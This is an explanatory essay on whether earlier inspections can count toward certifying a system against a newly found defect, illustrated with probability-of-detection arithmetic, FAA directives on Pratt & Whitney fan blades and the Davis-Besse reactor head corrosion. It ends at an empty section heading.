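# Reusing Earlier Inspections and Evaluations to Certify a System Against a Newly Identified Defect

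## What it means to credit a past check

Makers, operators and regulators check a safety-critical system in the factory, before first use, and at intervals while it runs. Each check looks for flaws that somebody has already thought of. Occasionally, a failure or a lucky observation reveals a new defect that none of the earlier checks set out to find. The affected unit comes out of service without dispute, but people disagree about what to do with the other units of the same design, which passed the same checks and are still running.

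Suppose a pump shaft breaks, and a laboratory traces the break to a crack that began beneath the surface, where the shaft steps down to a smaller diameter. A thousand shafts of the same design remain in use. All have clean inspection records, but the inspectors were looking for cracks open to the surface. The owners can pull every shaft and test it for the new kind of crack, but this is slow and expensive, and it may interrupt safety functions that some of the pumps perform. Or they can argue that the existing inspections should count toward showing that the shafts are sound. A regulator who agrees credits those inspections, which means accepting them, wholly or partly, toward a present requirement. The same choice has come up for airliner fan blades, nuclear reactors, a rocket's software, certified security chips and AI models.

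### Inspections, certificates and safety cases

The *inspection* entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adapted from an international vocabulary, defines an inspection as the examination of an item to determine whether it conforms with detailed requirements or, on the basis of professional judgement, with general ones. The US Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009), a handbook on examining parts without damaging them, uses "inspection" for the examination alone and "evaluation" for the examination plus the statistical and engineering analysis of its data. AI developers use "evaluation" for test runs in which they give a model tasks and score what it does.

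The *certification* entry in the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) terminology defines certification as third-party attestation about products, processes, systems or persons. Inspection and certification are both forms of conformity assessment, which ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines as demonstrating that an object fulfils specified requirements. Because a certificate covers only the requirements that somebody specified, every certificate for the thousand shafts can be correct while cracks grow under their surfaces.

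A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. It is meant to cover more than a list of requirements does. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The standard definition it repeats limits the claim to "a given application in a given operating environment", so a safety case for a pump no longer applies if the pump is moved to hotter water.

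A defeater is anything that weakens or invalidates such an argument. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) give the example of the claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind, which holds unless there is unexpected wind shear higher up. They stress that defeaters keep appearing after a safety case is finished, during audits and maintenance, and want each one linked to the system version and operating context where it was found.

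*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of defeater. Rebutting defeaters give a reason to think a claim false, undermining defeaters give a reason to distrust the evidence, and undercutting defeaters expose a gap between sound evidence and the conclusion. The crack in the broken shaft rebuts the claim that that shaft was safe. It does not rebut the same claim about the other thousand shafts, since nobody has found a crack in any of them. The old inspections may also be accurate about the surface. For these shafts, the defeater is an undercutting one, because the owners can no longer infer "sound shaft" from "no surface cracks". *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) contrasts a reason to believe the opposite of a conclusion with a reason to doubt it, and the owners have a reason to doubt that their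 shafts are sound.

According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a safety case is incomplete until its team has either refuted each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. Crediting a past check is an attempt to refute the new defeater with existing evidence.

The credit can be partial. *Reusable Software Components* (2004), a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advisory circular on reusing software across aircraft projects, gives the clearest official scale. Full credit means that the earlier work completely satisfies an objective of the software standard. Partial credit leaves the new applicant some of the work, and no credit leaves all of it. If the applicant has to do anything further, the credit is not full, even if the developer has spelled out every remaining step. The FAA awards credit separately for each objective, which is also a good approach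 for new defects. The shafts' old inspections, for example, keep whatever credit they had for surface cracks, and only their credit for the crack under the surface is in question.

### Four ways to use an old check

The most direct argument for crediting a past check is that its method would have shown the new defect anyway. An inspector who ran ultrasound through a shaft to look for voids might well have picked up a crack under the step too. For this argument, the owners need a figure, or a defensible estimate, for how often the method detects a defect of this kind, size and position. They also need to know that the inspector covered the right spot, and the shaft must be the same one, in the same state, as on the day of the inspection.

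Sometimes the old instrument picked up the defect but the inspector did not report it. Re-reading the stored records may then recover it. The Department of Defense handbook distinguishes two thresholds. The inspection threshold is the smallest signal that the system records, below which a signal cannot be told from noise. The decision threshold, which is never lower, is the level at which the inspector counts a signal as a flaw. If an instrument records everything above 20 millivolts and the inspector acts only on signals above 100, a crack that gave 60 millivolts would be reported as a clean result, but its signal would still be in the file. Re-reading could not recover a crack that gave 10 millivolts, because the instrument would not have recorded its signal.

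How much engineers can learn from rereading an inspection record depends on what it contains. Some systems store an image or a signal, but others store only "hit" or "miss", and a page of "miss" entries supports no new conclusion. The records also have to be complete. If the inspectors kept traces only for shafts that had raised a query, engineers cannot use the archive to reassess the rest.

Owners with no useful record for a unit may turn to a similarity argument: another unit or system was checked and found free of the defect, and the two are alike in the respects that matter. But nobody knows which respects matter until the cause is known. If the crack comes from the shape of the step, every shaft made to that drawing is alike. If it comes from one bad batch of steel, two shafts made to the same drawing may have nothing relevant in common. The Department of Defense handbook sets a sensible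 condition for carrying detection results from one inspection system to a similar one, which is that engineers can identify and assess the possible differences between them. It also warns against pooling data with an example in which an analyst combines inspection data from four different engine disks into one "average" detection curve that represents none of them.

Similarity is easier to define for software. The FAA wants every user who claims reuse credit to have the same configuration of the component, and the developer's assumptions may extend to the source code and the compiler type and settings. An applicant who departs from an assumption loses the credit that depended on it. Even an identical component is not approved automatically, because each new project can raise new concerns about installation, safety, operation, function or performance.

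The remaining argument is that the system has run for years without trouble. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists operational and field data, such as logs and monitoring, as a kind of evidence alongside testing and comparison. Operating history is one more check, with its own chance of revealing the defect, and that chance can be tiny. If the crack takes ten years to break a shaft, a cracked shaft and a sound one will have the same record after five. For this history to count, the past use must resemble the use now in question, and operators must have reported the problems they saw. The FAA asks anyone reusing a component to investigate its in-service experience for safety problems. Under the circular, a troubled history can delay acceptance, but a clean one does not replace the other conditions.

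A later change can undermine any of these arguments. Once a developer modifies a reusable component, the FAA no longer accepts it under the old acceptance letter, and the parties must analyse what the change affects and which tests to repeat. An airworthiness directive, the FAA's binding order to correct an unsafe condition, may end a component's reusable status because of what people have learned about it, even if its code hasn't changed.

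### Probability of detection

All four arguments depend on the probability of detection, which is the chance that a given check reports a given defect when the defect is there. Statisticians call it sensitivity. It varies with the defect as well as the method. For example, dye that seeps into open cracks may reveal nearly all surface cracks of a certain length but no buried ones.

For cracks, engineers usually plot the probability of detection against crack size. They often quote a single point on the curve, the size that an inspection finds 90% of the time, stated with 95% confidence. Because the curve comes from a limited trial, a best estimate of that size will be too small about half the time. Engineers therefore quote a larger size, calculated so that it would exceed the true one in 95% of similar trials. According to the Department of Defense handbook, the purpose of such trials is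 "to determine the largest crack the system can miss".

Engineers get these figures by having inspectors examine specimens with planted flaws, which have to resemble the real ones. Location and orientation matter (a corner crack is a different target from a surface crack), as do the alloy, the surface finish and the stresses left in the metal. A figure for surface cracks therefore does not apply to the crack under the step. Even a figure for the right defect may overstate how well the inspection works in the field. Cherry and Knott (2022), in *What Is Probability of Detection?*, point out that engineers tend to develop inspections in tightly controlled laboratories, while in the field the parts, sensors, operators and surroundings vary. For the same reason, the Department of Defense handbook rules out running a trial with only the inspector known to be the most capable.

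Almost by definition, nobody ran the trial for a newly identified defect. Somebody could run one now with the old equipment and new specimens, but the handbook notes that there may not be time when an unexpected problem in the field would keep the fleet idle during the trial. It suggests estimating the probability-of-detection curve from available data and physical models instead, a method it describes as still evolving. So the owners will often have a range for the probability of detection rather than a single number.

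### What a clean check leaves behind

Write p for the chance that a shaft has the defect before anyone consults its old inspection, and s for the probability of detection. Assume for now that the inspection never raises a false alarm. A shaft can come through clean in two ways. It has the defect and the inspection missed it, with probability p(1−s), or it is sound, with probability 1−p. The chance that a shaft with a clean inspection still has the defect is the missed share of all the clean results:

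$$P(\text{defect} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+(1-p)}$$

If p is 5%, about 50 of the thousand shafts have the crack. With s at 0.9, the old inspection would have caught 45 of them, leaving 5 cracked shafts among the 955 that passed, or about 0.5%. With s at 0.3, it would have caught 15, leaving 35 among the 985 that passed, or about 3.6%. With s at zero, all thousand shafts would have passed, and the chance that any one of them is cracked stays at 5%.

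| Probability of detection (s) | Cracked shafts among those that passed | Chance a clean shaft has the crack | Same, with a 2% chance that the crack began after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 of 955 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 0.3 | 35 of 985 | 3.6% | 5.5% |
| 0 | 50 of 1,000 | 5% | 6.9% |

The top row shows roughly the most that one good inspection can do. Iowa State University's *Reliably Detected Flaw Size* makes the same point about aircraft. If an inspection detects 90% of flaws of a given size, it misses about one in ten, so it cuts the chance that such a flaw remains by about a factor of ten. The FAA's target for commercial aircraft is a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, so most of the risk reduction needed to meet it has to come from other sources.

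Now suppose the owners know only that s lies somewhere between 0 and 0.9. The answer then lies anywhere from 0.5% to 5%, and the formula alone can't narrow that range. If they believe every value of s in the range is equally likely, they can use the average, 0.45, and get about 2.8%. This is a coherent betting rate for one shaft, but it is misleading for the fleet, because all the shafts went through the same kind of inspection and share the same unknown s. The fleet could have as few as five cracked shafts or as many as fifty, and an average of 28 doesn't show that range.

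A long record of clean inspections does not solve the problem either. If two inspections each had an s of 0.9 and missed cracks independently, two clean results would reduce the probability of a crack from 5% to about 0.05%. But an inspection that missed a crack because of the crack's position will tend to miss it again next year for the same reason. The Department of Defense handbook lists as a common misconception the idea that repeated inspections with the same system improve detection. Where s is zero, the probability stays at 5% even after twenty clean inspections, whether or not they are independent.

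The last column of the table accounts for cracks that start after the inspection. Suppose a shaft that was sound when inspected has a 2% chance of having developed the crack since. The 0.5% from the top row then rises to about 2.5%, and nearly four-fifths of that comes from cracks that did not exist at the time of the inspection. Even a perfect inspection would leave 2%. Past a certain point, it is pointless to argue over how good the old method was, and more useful to ask how long ago the inspection took place and what has happened to the shaft since.

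False alarms have little effect when they are rare. If the inspection wrongly fails 5% of sound shafts, the top-row figure rises from 0.52% to 0.55%. But a pass is no evidence of soundness if the inspection fails sound shafts as often as cracked ones. An inspector who fails half of all shafts at random "detects" half the cracked ones, but a pass from that inspector leaves the chance of a crack at 5%.

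The least certain number in the calculation may well be p. One broken shaft shows that the defect is possible but gives little evidence of how common it is. With s at 0.9, a p of 1% falls to about 0.1%, and a p of 20% falls to about 2.4%. Owners can learn about p directly by removing a sample of shafts and cutting them open, which can be more useful than spending another month searching the archive.

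### Absence of a finding and a finding of absence

An inspection file that records no crack is evidence that the shaft has none only to the extent that the inspection would have detected one. If s is the probability of detection, a clean inspection multiplies the odds of a defect by 1−s. Suppose the probability of a crack under the step was 5% before the inspection, which is odds of 1 to 19. If s is 0.9, a clean result lowers the odds to 1 to 190, which goes a fair way toward establishing that the shaft had no crack on the day of the inspection. If s is zero, the odds stay at 1 to 19, and the file shows only that someone inspected the shaft for something else.

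Feakins and colleagues make a related complaint about recent safety cases for advanced AI, which they read as presenting a model as safe to deploy because the developer cannot find problems with it at deployment. They argue that aircraft engines are safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that a test flight without a crash is only a small part of the argument. In the formula, sound design decisions lower p, the chance that the defect was ever there, while tests can only catch defects that remain. A clean test is still strong evidence if its s is known to be high, whoever runs it, but a developer who can show neither a low p nor a known s can report only that no defect was found.

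## Airworthiness directives and the Pratt and Whitney fan blades

Owners in US civil aviation ask so often whether earlier work meets a new requirement that the FAA has standard wording for the answer. When the FAA finds an unsafe condition in an aircraft or engine and judges that it is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design, it issues an airworthiness directive under Part 39 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The directive lists the inspections and repairs that operators must carry out and the operating limits they must follow. Under Section 39.7, reproduced in an FAA working group's *Summary Sheet* on Part 39 (2011), anyone who operates a product that does not meet an applicable directive is in violation. Section 39.9 makes each such flight a separate violation.

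A directive therefore starts from a similarity argument that counts against the owner. When one blade breaks, the FAA suspects every blade of the same design, and a clean inspection record helps the owner only to the extent that the FAA accepts it.

### How a directive treats earlier work

In a directive on engine fan blades, the FAA (2019) told operators to comply within set times "unless already done". This phrase excuses an operator who has already done what the directive requires, but it is less help to one who has only done something similar.

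Close matches are common because airlines tend to act early. When a manufacturer learns of a problem, it issues a service bulletin with instructions for inspecting or fixing the part. Airlines often do the work as soon as the bulletin or the proposed directive comes out. By the time the FAA issues the final directive, the manufacturer may have revised the bulletin, and the FAA may require the newer revision. A second working group warned in the FAA's *Summary Sheet* (2011) on drafting directives that airlines that did the work early then risk being out of compliance.

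The FAA gives credit for earlier work through a credit paragraph in the directive. While drafting the directive, the FAA's engineer decides whether work done under an earlier revision of a document should count, notes any limits or extra steps, and then names the document in the directive. In the working group's model wording, operators get credit for actions they carried out under one Boeing bulletin, identified by its number and its date, 6 December 2006. An operator who inspected the same part just as carefully under a different document gets no credit under such a paragraph.

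Credit for earlier inspections can be narrow. The draft of the 2019 fan-blade directive did not cover inspections done under revisions of the bulletin earlier than Revision 6, so an airline that had used an older revision would have had to inspect again or ask for individual approval. Pratt & Whitney, the engine's manufacturer, and Japan Airlines asked the FAA to credit those inspections too. The FAA agreed and changed the wording, saying that the inspections met the directive's intended safety requirements.

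This individual approval is called an alternative method of compliance. The operator proposes a different way of dealing with the unsafe condition, and the manager of the responsible FAA office accepts or refuses it. Industry members of the Part 39 working group complained that they needed such approvals even to work around typographical errors in bulletins. But the group acknowledged that some operators had departed from a bulletin and failed to correct the unsafe condition, which is a good reason for the FAA to review each departure.

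Operators also cannot undo the work a directive requires. A minority of the group argued that an operator who had once carried out the required action had no further obligation under Part 39. The FAA rejected that reading in its *Airworthiness Directives Legal Interpretation* (2016). Installing a new part may end the need for repeated inspections, but the operator cannot later put the old part back.

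### An overhaul in 1983 and a directive from 1996

In AviationPros' *Previously Complied With* (2007), repair station inspector Noel Wilton describes a false claim of compliance. He was checking the records of a Piper PA-28-180, a light aircraft, against directive 96-09-10, which required owners to remove certain iron and aluminium impellers from the oil pumps of Lycoming engines. Two lists of directives drawn up by a repair station in 2004 and 2005 showed this one as "Complied with at overhaul" on 13 December 1983, but the FAA did not issue it until 1996.

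The entry could be right despite the dates. If the overhaul shop had happened to fit impellers that the FAA still accepted in 1996, there would have been nothing to remove. To claim credit on that basis, the owner would need the part numbers from the overhaul and good reason to think nobody had changed the pump since.

The logbook had neither. The 1983 entry listed no parts and recorded only that the shop had complied with all directives and bulletins current at the time. Wilton adds that the impellers in use in 1983 were the ones the directive later condemned. A few pages on, he found a parts list from a 1986 repair, in which a shop had installed a used impeller of a condemned aluminium type, so even a perfect record from 1983 would have been out of date by then.

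The directive required removing the impeller within five years. When mechanics finally opened the pump, they found the old impeller still inside and replaced it with a hardened steel one. Wilton warns that "previously complied with" in a logbook is often an assumption based on a sparse entry from years before.

### United 1175 and the note "paint"

The fan blade records did come from the right inspection of the right part. On 13 February 2018, United Airlines flight 1175, a Boeing 777 bound for Honolulu, lost a fan blade from its right engine, a Pratt & Whitney PW4077. The crew shut down the engine and landed, and nobody was hurt. In its *Aviation Incident Final Report*, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, traced the fracture to a fatigue crack that began at the wall of a cavity inside the blade.

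The blades are hollow titanium, about 40 inches long. Pratt & Whitney had inspected the blade at its last overhaul, in July 2015, with fluorescent dye and thermal acoustic imaging. The company had developed the imaging method in about 2005 to look for internal cracks, and only that method had a realistic chance of finding a crack that began in the cavity wall.

For thermal acoustic imaging, technicians coat the blade with a paint that conducts and radiates heat, attach sonic transducers to its root and make the whole blade vibrate. The faces of any crack rub together and warm up. A thermal camera detects the warmth on the outer surface, and a computer amplifies the signal and displays it. An inspector then decides what caused each warm spot. Grit in the cavities and poorly bonded paint can also cause warm spots, and neither is a reason to scrap the blade. An inspector who can't identify the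 cause may have the blade repainted and scanned again, or send it to an engineer for ultrasound or X-rays.

The stored records showed that the method had detected an indication at the site of the crack twice, a small one in March 2010 and a larger one in July 2015. Both times the inspector attributed it to the paint and returned the blade to service. He wrote "paint" on the 2015 record. The blade flew another 1,464 cycles (flights) before it broke.

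Paint was a reasonable guess. According to Aerossurance's *NDI Process Failures Preceded Boeing 777 PW4077 Fan Blade Off (FBO) Event*, flaking paint affected perhaps a quarter of the blades, while confirmed cracks were extremely rare. But the inspectors could easily have tested the guess by comparing the two scans. A warm spot caused by bad paint should disappear after repainting, and one that comes back larger in the same place five years later probably has another cause. The NTSB does not mention anyone making this comparison.

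The NTSB blamed the way Pratt & Whitney ran the inspection. After inspecting more than 9,000 blades, the company still classed the process as a "new and emerging technology", which let the company operate without a formal training and certification programme. The two inspectors had each had about 40 hours of on-the-job training. The usual certification for ultrasonic inspection requires 40 hours in a classroom and 1,600 hours of practice. When the company did offer a course, it kept both inspectors away to work through a backlog of blades. The engineers also did not tell them whether the blades they rejected had turned out to be cracked, so they had little chance to learn what a crack looked like on the screen.

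The equipment responded to this crack both times, but the inspectors dismissed it, so a trial of the camera and transducers alone would have overstated the probability of detection.

### Reading 9,606 records again

Because Pratt & Whitney had kept the images, it could look for the same mistake elsewhere without taking every engine apart. It reviewed the records of all 9,606 blades of this type that it had inspected. The NTSB reports do not give the outcome, but Aviation Week's *Fan Blade Fatigue Evidence In United 777 Engine Failure* reports that about 300 blades were removed as a result. Most of these were probably sound, since the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2023) on the later Denver failure lists only seven cracked blades that thermal acoustic imaging had identified before a new ultrasonic test was introduced. Removing hundreds of blades to catch a few cracked ones is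 still reasonable, because a missed crack could cause an engine failure in flight.

The review also passed at least one blade that it should have rejected. United Airlines flight 328 lost a blade from another PW4077 on 20 February 2021, about five minutes after leaving Denver for Honolulu. The engine caught fire, and pieces of its casing fell on a suburb. Again, nobody was hurt. The blade had flown 2,979 cycles since its overhaul in 2016, less than half the 6,500 then allowed between inspections.

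In the April 2016 scan, the software marked two low-level indications very close to the origin of the crack that later broke the blade. The inspector classed them as "extraneous", meaning camera noise or loose grit. The procedure then in force called for either a second scan on new paint or a team review of such indications. The NTSB found no record of either. After the 2018 failure, reviewers went back to the images, agreed with the inspector and left the blade in service. After the blade broke, investigators read the images a third time and concluded that the two indications had probably come from the crack.

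The crack had probably grown past 0.063 inches by the time the blade was scanned in 2016. The NTSB estimated from marks on the fracture surface that the crack took 3,150 cycles to grow from 0.063 to 0.199 inches, and the blade flew only 2,979 cycles after the overhaul. The scanning equipment seems to have responded only weakly to the crack.

By 2021, readers knew exactly where the crack had started. The 2018 reviewers had to judge faint spots on thousands of blades without that knowledge, so it would be unfair to conclude that they missed something obvious. But they could have caught this blade without getting better at judging faint spots. A search for every file with an ambiguous indication and no second scan or team review would have found it.

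The review's own probability of detection is unknown. It cannot be calculated from the single known miss because nobody knows how many of the 9,606 blades had cracks at the time.

### What the FAA ordered, and what it credited

The FAA issued three directives on these blades, and it treated earlier inspections differently in each.

| Directive | Inspection | Longest interval | Earlier work that counted |
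|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Thermal acoustic imaging | 6,500 cycles | First scan, if done under Revision 6 of the bulletin or an earlier revision |
| 2021 (emergency) | One thermal acoustic scan before the next flight | None set | No credit paragraph |
| 2022 | Ultrasound before the next flight, plus thermal acoustic imaging | 275 or 550 cycles for ultrasound, depending on the area; 1,000 for imaging | Ultrasound under three named instructions; a scan within the last 1,000 cycles |

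The FAA issued an emergency directive three days after the Denver failure and then published it as *Airworthiness Directives; Pratt & Whitney Division Turbofan Engines* (2021). The directive kept the words "unless already done", which could help an operator who had inspected after receiving the emergency notice in February and before the published rule took effect in March. Scans from earlier years did not count. The NTSB describes the directive's effect as grounding every 777 with these engines until its blades had been through a one-time scan.

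The FAA thus refused to rely on old scans but ordered new ones by the same method. This was sensible because any crack that an inspector had missed years earlier would have grown and become easier to find. Pratt & Whitney had also revised its inspection procedure since 2018 and given inspectors more detailed examples of what to accept and reject.

A regulator who refuses credit for earlier inspections may impose a long delay as well as an expense. The FAA estimated that new scans for all 104 affected engines on US-registered aircraft would cost $194,480 in labour, less than the price of two new blades. That figure leaves out the cost of grounding the aircraft. Aerossurance relayed a suggestion that Pratt & Whitney could inspect only 12 sets of blades a month, and at that rate the US engines alone would have taken more than eight months.

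The FAA replaced both directives with *Airworthiness Directives; Pratt & Whitney Division Turbofan Engines* (2022). A directive that supersedes another also replaces its credit paragraph, so operators had to work out again how much credit their old inspections earned. A blade with 2,979 cycles since its last scan, like the one that broke over Denver, could have flown another 3,521 cycles before its next scan under the 2019 directive, but the 2022 directive required a scan before it flew again. A blade with 600 cycles since its last scan could still fly another 400 before the next one was due.

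The FAA did not count any thermal acoustic scan, however recent, toward the new ultrasonic inspection. Ultrasound can find small cracks that thermal acoustic imaging misses. The FAA credited only earlier ultrasonic inspections done under two Pratt & Whitney special instructions from 2021 or a revision of one of them. One of these covered only the flow path, the part of the blade near the hub where the Denver crack began, so an operator who had used it still had to inspect the middle of the blade.

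The shorter intervals made the programme less dependent on any single reading. The Denver crack took about 3,150 cycles to grow between the two measured sizes. With a 6,500-cycle interval, a crack could grow that much without being scanned. A crack growing at the same rate would undergo about three scans at 1,000-cycle intervals, or 11 ultrasonic inspections at 275-cycle intervals. These inspections are not independent chances to detect the crack, but a crack becomes easier to see as it grows.

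The engineers could set these intervals without knowing which blades were most at risk. Metallurgists found carbon contamination and a machining flaw in the Denver blade, and a different weak spot in the metal of the United 1175 blade. If the FAA had limited the directive to blades that shared the first known cause, it could have missed blades with the second. According to the NTSB, the cracks grew at a fairly stable and predictable rate whatever had started them, so one schedule could cover the whole fleet.

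By January 2023, ultrasound had produced indications in 102 blades. Pratt & Whitney had cut up 15 of these and confirmed cracks in nine. It chose the most suspicious blades first, so the same proportion probably does not hold for the other 87. Earlier reviewers did not necessarily miss all nine cracks, because some may have started after the last scan or been too small for it to detect.

The 2019 credit paragraph probably helped keep the Denver blade in service. The blade was old enough that the FAA required a scan within 500 cycles or 180 days of 22 March 2019, unless an earlier scan qualified for credit. Its last scan was in April 2016, and it was still flying in February 2021. The NTSB does not explain how United complied, but unless the airline had another approval, it must have relied on the 2016 scan.

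That scan was of the right kind and date for credit. But the file had no record of the required second scan or team review, so it is doubtful that the inspector had completed the procedure. In this respect the file was not much better than the Lycoming logbook. Its images probably showed the crack, but they were marked "extraneous," and the 2018 reviewers accepted that verdict. Engineers who return to an old record, as they later did in France with ultrasonic records of reactor welds, therefore have to judge the signal again themselves, or they will accept any mistake in the original verdict.

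## Davis-Besse: old visual inspections offered against a new kind of crack

In the autumn of 2001, FirstEnergy, the owner of the Davis-Besse nuclear power station in Ohio, argued that earlier inspections showed it was safe to run the reactor until the following spring before checking it for a newly identified kind of crack. Unlike Pratt & Whitney's inspectors, who misread images of the spots where the blades later broke, the inspectors at Davis-Besse had not seen some of the parts at issue. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) drafted an order to shut the reactor down sooner, then accepted a compromise.

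### Why the direction of a crack matters

Davis-Besse is a pressurized water reactor. Its fuel sits in a steel vessel of water at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch, under a domed lid called the head. The head is 6.63 inches thick (NRC, 2002). Sixty-nine tubes about 4 inches across, called nozzles, pass through it, and most carry the mechanisms that move the control rods. Stainless steel cladding lines the inside of the head to prevent corrosion, but the designers did not count on it to hold pressure.

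The nozzles are made of Alloy 600, a nickel alloy that can crack slowly under stress in hot reactor water. An axial crack, which runs along the tube, lets water seep out but leaves the tube in one piece. A circumferential crack runs around the tube, and if it grows far enough, the pressure can eject the nozzle from the head. Cooling water then escapes through the hole, and the fuel may melt if the emergency cooling fails. In 1993 the NRC's staff judged that nozzle cracks were no immediate danger, because they expected mostly axial cracks, which would leak visibly before a nozzle failed.

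Duke Energy's findings at Oconee unit 3, a similar reactor in South Carolina, upset that judgement in February 2001. Reactor water contains boric acid, which leaves crystals where the water leaks and evaporates. Workers found small deposits, less than a cubic inch, at nine of Oconee's 69 nozzles. They could see such small deposits because they had cleaned the head at the previous shutdown. While repairing two of the nozzles, they discovered cracks that ran about 165 degrees round the tube. Ultrasound had already shown something there, but the inspectors had taken it for harmless surface crazing.

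### Bulletin 2001-01

On 3 August 2001, the NRC sent Bulletin 2001-01, *Circumferential Cracking of Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Penetration Nozzles*, to every operator of a pressurized water reactor. The bulletin used an industry ranking based on how long and how hot each reactor had run. A reactor's score was the number of years at full power it still needed to match Oconee 3's condition in early 2001. A score under five, such as Davis-Besse's 3.1, meant high susceptibility, five to thirty meant moderate, and over thirty meant low. Reactors with known cracks formed a separate group.

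The ranking was a similarity argument, and the NRC accepted it only as a starting point, with "large uncertainties and no predictive capability". An earlier version had put Arkansas Nuclear One unit 1 more than 15 years behind the most susceptible plant, but the unit's nozzles had cracked.

Operators had 30 days to describe their head inspections from the past four years, including anything that had blocked the view, and to set out their plans. Those with highly susceptible reactors who did not intend to inspect by 31 December 2001 had to explain why they would still meet the NRC's requirements until they inspected.

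For these reactors, the NRC wanted a "qualified visual examination" of every nozzle. The operator had to show that a cracked nozzle at its own plant would leak enough to leave a visible deposit, and that neither insulation nor old deposits would hide it. An operator who couldn't show this might need ultrasound or a similar test of the metal itself.

*Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a review by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, names only two highly susceptible reactors whose operators did not plan to inspect by the deadline. One was D.C. Cook unit 2, whose operator proposed inspecting in mid-January. The NRC agreed, crediting the reactor for a month it had spent shut down that autumn, which was easy to justify because the cracks grow with the time a reactor spends hot. The other was Davis-Besse, whose operator, FirstEnergy, made a request for credit that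 was much harder to assess.

### FirstEnergy's case for waiting

FirstEnergy's Rodney Cook (2001) circulated a draft reply to the bulletin on 23 August. According to the draft, workers had examined the head in April 1998 and April 2000 with a small camera on a pole. In 2000 they had inspected "approximately 90%" of the nozzles and seen no evidence of nozzle leakage. There was boric acid on the head, but the draft attributed it to water that had run down the nozzles from the flanges, which are bolted joints above the head.

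The draft also argued that a cracked nozzle would have left visible signs. Each nozzle fits tightly in its hole when cold, but calculations suggested that the gap opens by up to about three thousandths of an inch in operation, enough for leaking water to reach the top of the head.

Framatome ANP, a contractor, had estimated that a crack already through the wall would take about four years to grow another quarter of the way round the nozzle. The calculation must have started from a crack halfway round, because a quarter of the circumference would still be intact after that growth, enough to hold with a safety factor of three. On this estimate, if no nozzle had leaked in April 2000, it seemed very unlikely that one would break before the spring of 2002. FirstEnergy therefore proposed to inspect in April 2002, after shutting down to refuel on 31 March.

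FirstEnergy later also cited a 1996 inspection. The NRC's staff counted the nozzles that workers had examined in each inspection, and *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision* (2002), a critique based on internal NRC papers, gives their counts. The table's other columns come from the NRC inspection team.

| Inspection | Nozzles examined | Leaking flanges recorded | Boric acid on the head |
|---|---|---|---|
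| 1996 | 65 of 69 (94%) | None | Patches, mostly white, with a brown stain at one nozzle |
| 1998 | 50 of 69 (72%) | One | Uneven layer near the centre, rust brown |
| 2000 | 45 of 69 (65%) | Five | Brown and red, over an inch thick on much of the head |

The same four nozzles at the top of the head went unexamined all three times. Inspectors had to insert the camera through 18 openings, each 5 by 7 inches, around the bottom of the structure that encloses the head. The curve of the dome made the top hard to see or clean. According to GAO, FirstEnergy had put off modifying that structure for more than a decade, mainly because of the cost.

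### The draft order and the compromise

The NRC had no specific guidance on when to order a shutdown, so its staff borrowed five safety principles from the guidance on amending licences. By mid-September they thought Davis-Besse met only one of the five, compliance with the existing inspection rules, and they later doubted even that. The rules let operators leave the insulation in place, so complying with them did not mean that anyone had seen every nozzle. The staff also thought the estimated risk of core damage was close to unacceptable, and very uncertain.

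Their strongest evidence came from other plants. Davis-Besse's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, had built six other reactors then licensed in the US. All six had cracked and leaking nozzles, and three had circumferential cracks. A FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse was probably leaking too. The plant's licence allowed no leakage through the pressure boundary, which is the vessel and pipework that hold the reactor water.

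The NRC nevertheless decided that it needed more direct proof of a leak before it could order a shutdown for breach of the licence. GAO pointed out that the NRC could get that proof only by shutting down the reactor. The FAA did not need such proof about any particular fan blade before it ordered inspections of them all.

The NRC instead drafted an order to close the plant by 31 December, on the ground that a potentially hazardous condition might exist. At the end of November, the agency told FirstEnergy that the order had gone to the commissioners and asked whether the company could do anything to make the order unnecessary. The next day FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February 2002, to run the reactor at 598°F instead of 605°F until then, and to assign an operator to start emergency cooling after an accident. The NRC accepted within several days.

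FirstEnergy had offered little besides the earlier date. An NRC engineer quoted in *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision* calculated that two months at the lower temperature would reduce crack growth by less than two degrees of a nozzle's circumference. The NRC's staff thought a dedicated operator would reduce the risk significantly, but the agency learned after the deal that the operator would also have other duties.

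### A hole in the head

FirstEnergy shut the reactor down on 16 February, tested all 69 nozzles with ultrasound, and found 24 cracks in five of them. Twenty-three of the cracks were axial. The other, in nozzle 2, was circumferential and went about halfway through the wall. So the people who had doubted that a nozzle was about to come out were probably right.

On 5 March workers were repairing nozzle 3 when their cutting machine unexpectedly turned 15 degrees. The nozzle had tipped over and was leaning on its neighbour. After clearing the boric acid from the head, they found a cavity of about 30 square inches beside the nozzle, where the full thickness of structural steel had gone and only the cladding was left. NRC's *Overview of Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* gives the cladding's thickness as about 3/8 inch, while the inspection team reported a range from 0.24 to 0.38 inches. The pressure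 had made the cladding bulge by about an eighth of an inch.

The cavity was a different defect from the one in dispute. Reactor water had leaked through the axial cracks, which the NRC had long regarded as the less serious kind, and boric acid from the water had eaten away the steel outside. Even an accurate calculation of how fast a crack grows around a nozzle could not have predicted this. The new ultrasonic tests, ordered to look for cracks, had not revealed the cavity either.

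The inspection team concluded that the corrosion had gone on for at least four years. FirstEnergy's investigators thought that a crack in nozzle 3 had broken through the wall between 1994 and 1996, so the nozzle was possibly leaking during the 1996 inspection and probably leaking during those in 1998 and 2000. In 2004 the NRC estimated that the head could have lasted 2 to 13 months past the shutdown date. At the low end of that range, it would have failed about two weeks after FirstEnergy had originally planned to shut down.

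### What the inspections could have shown
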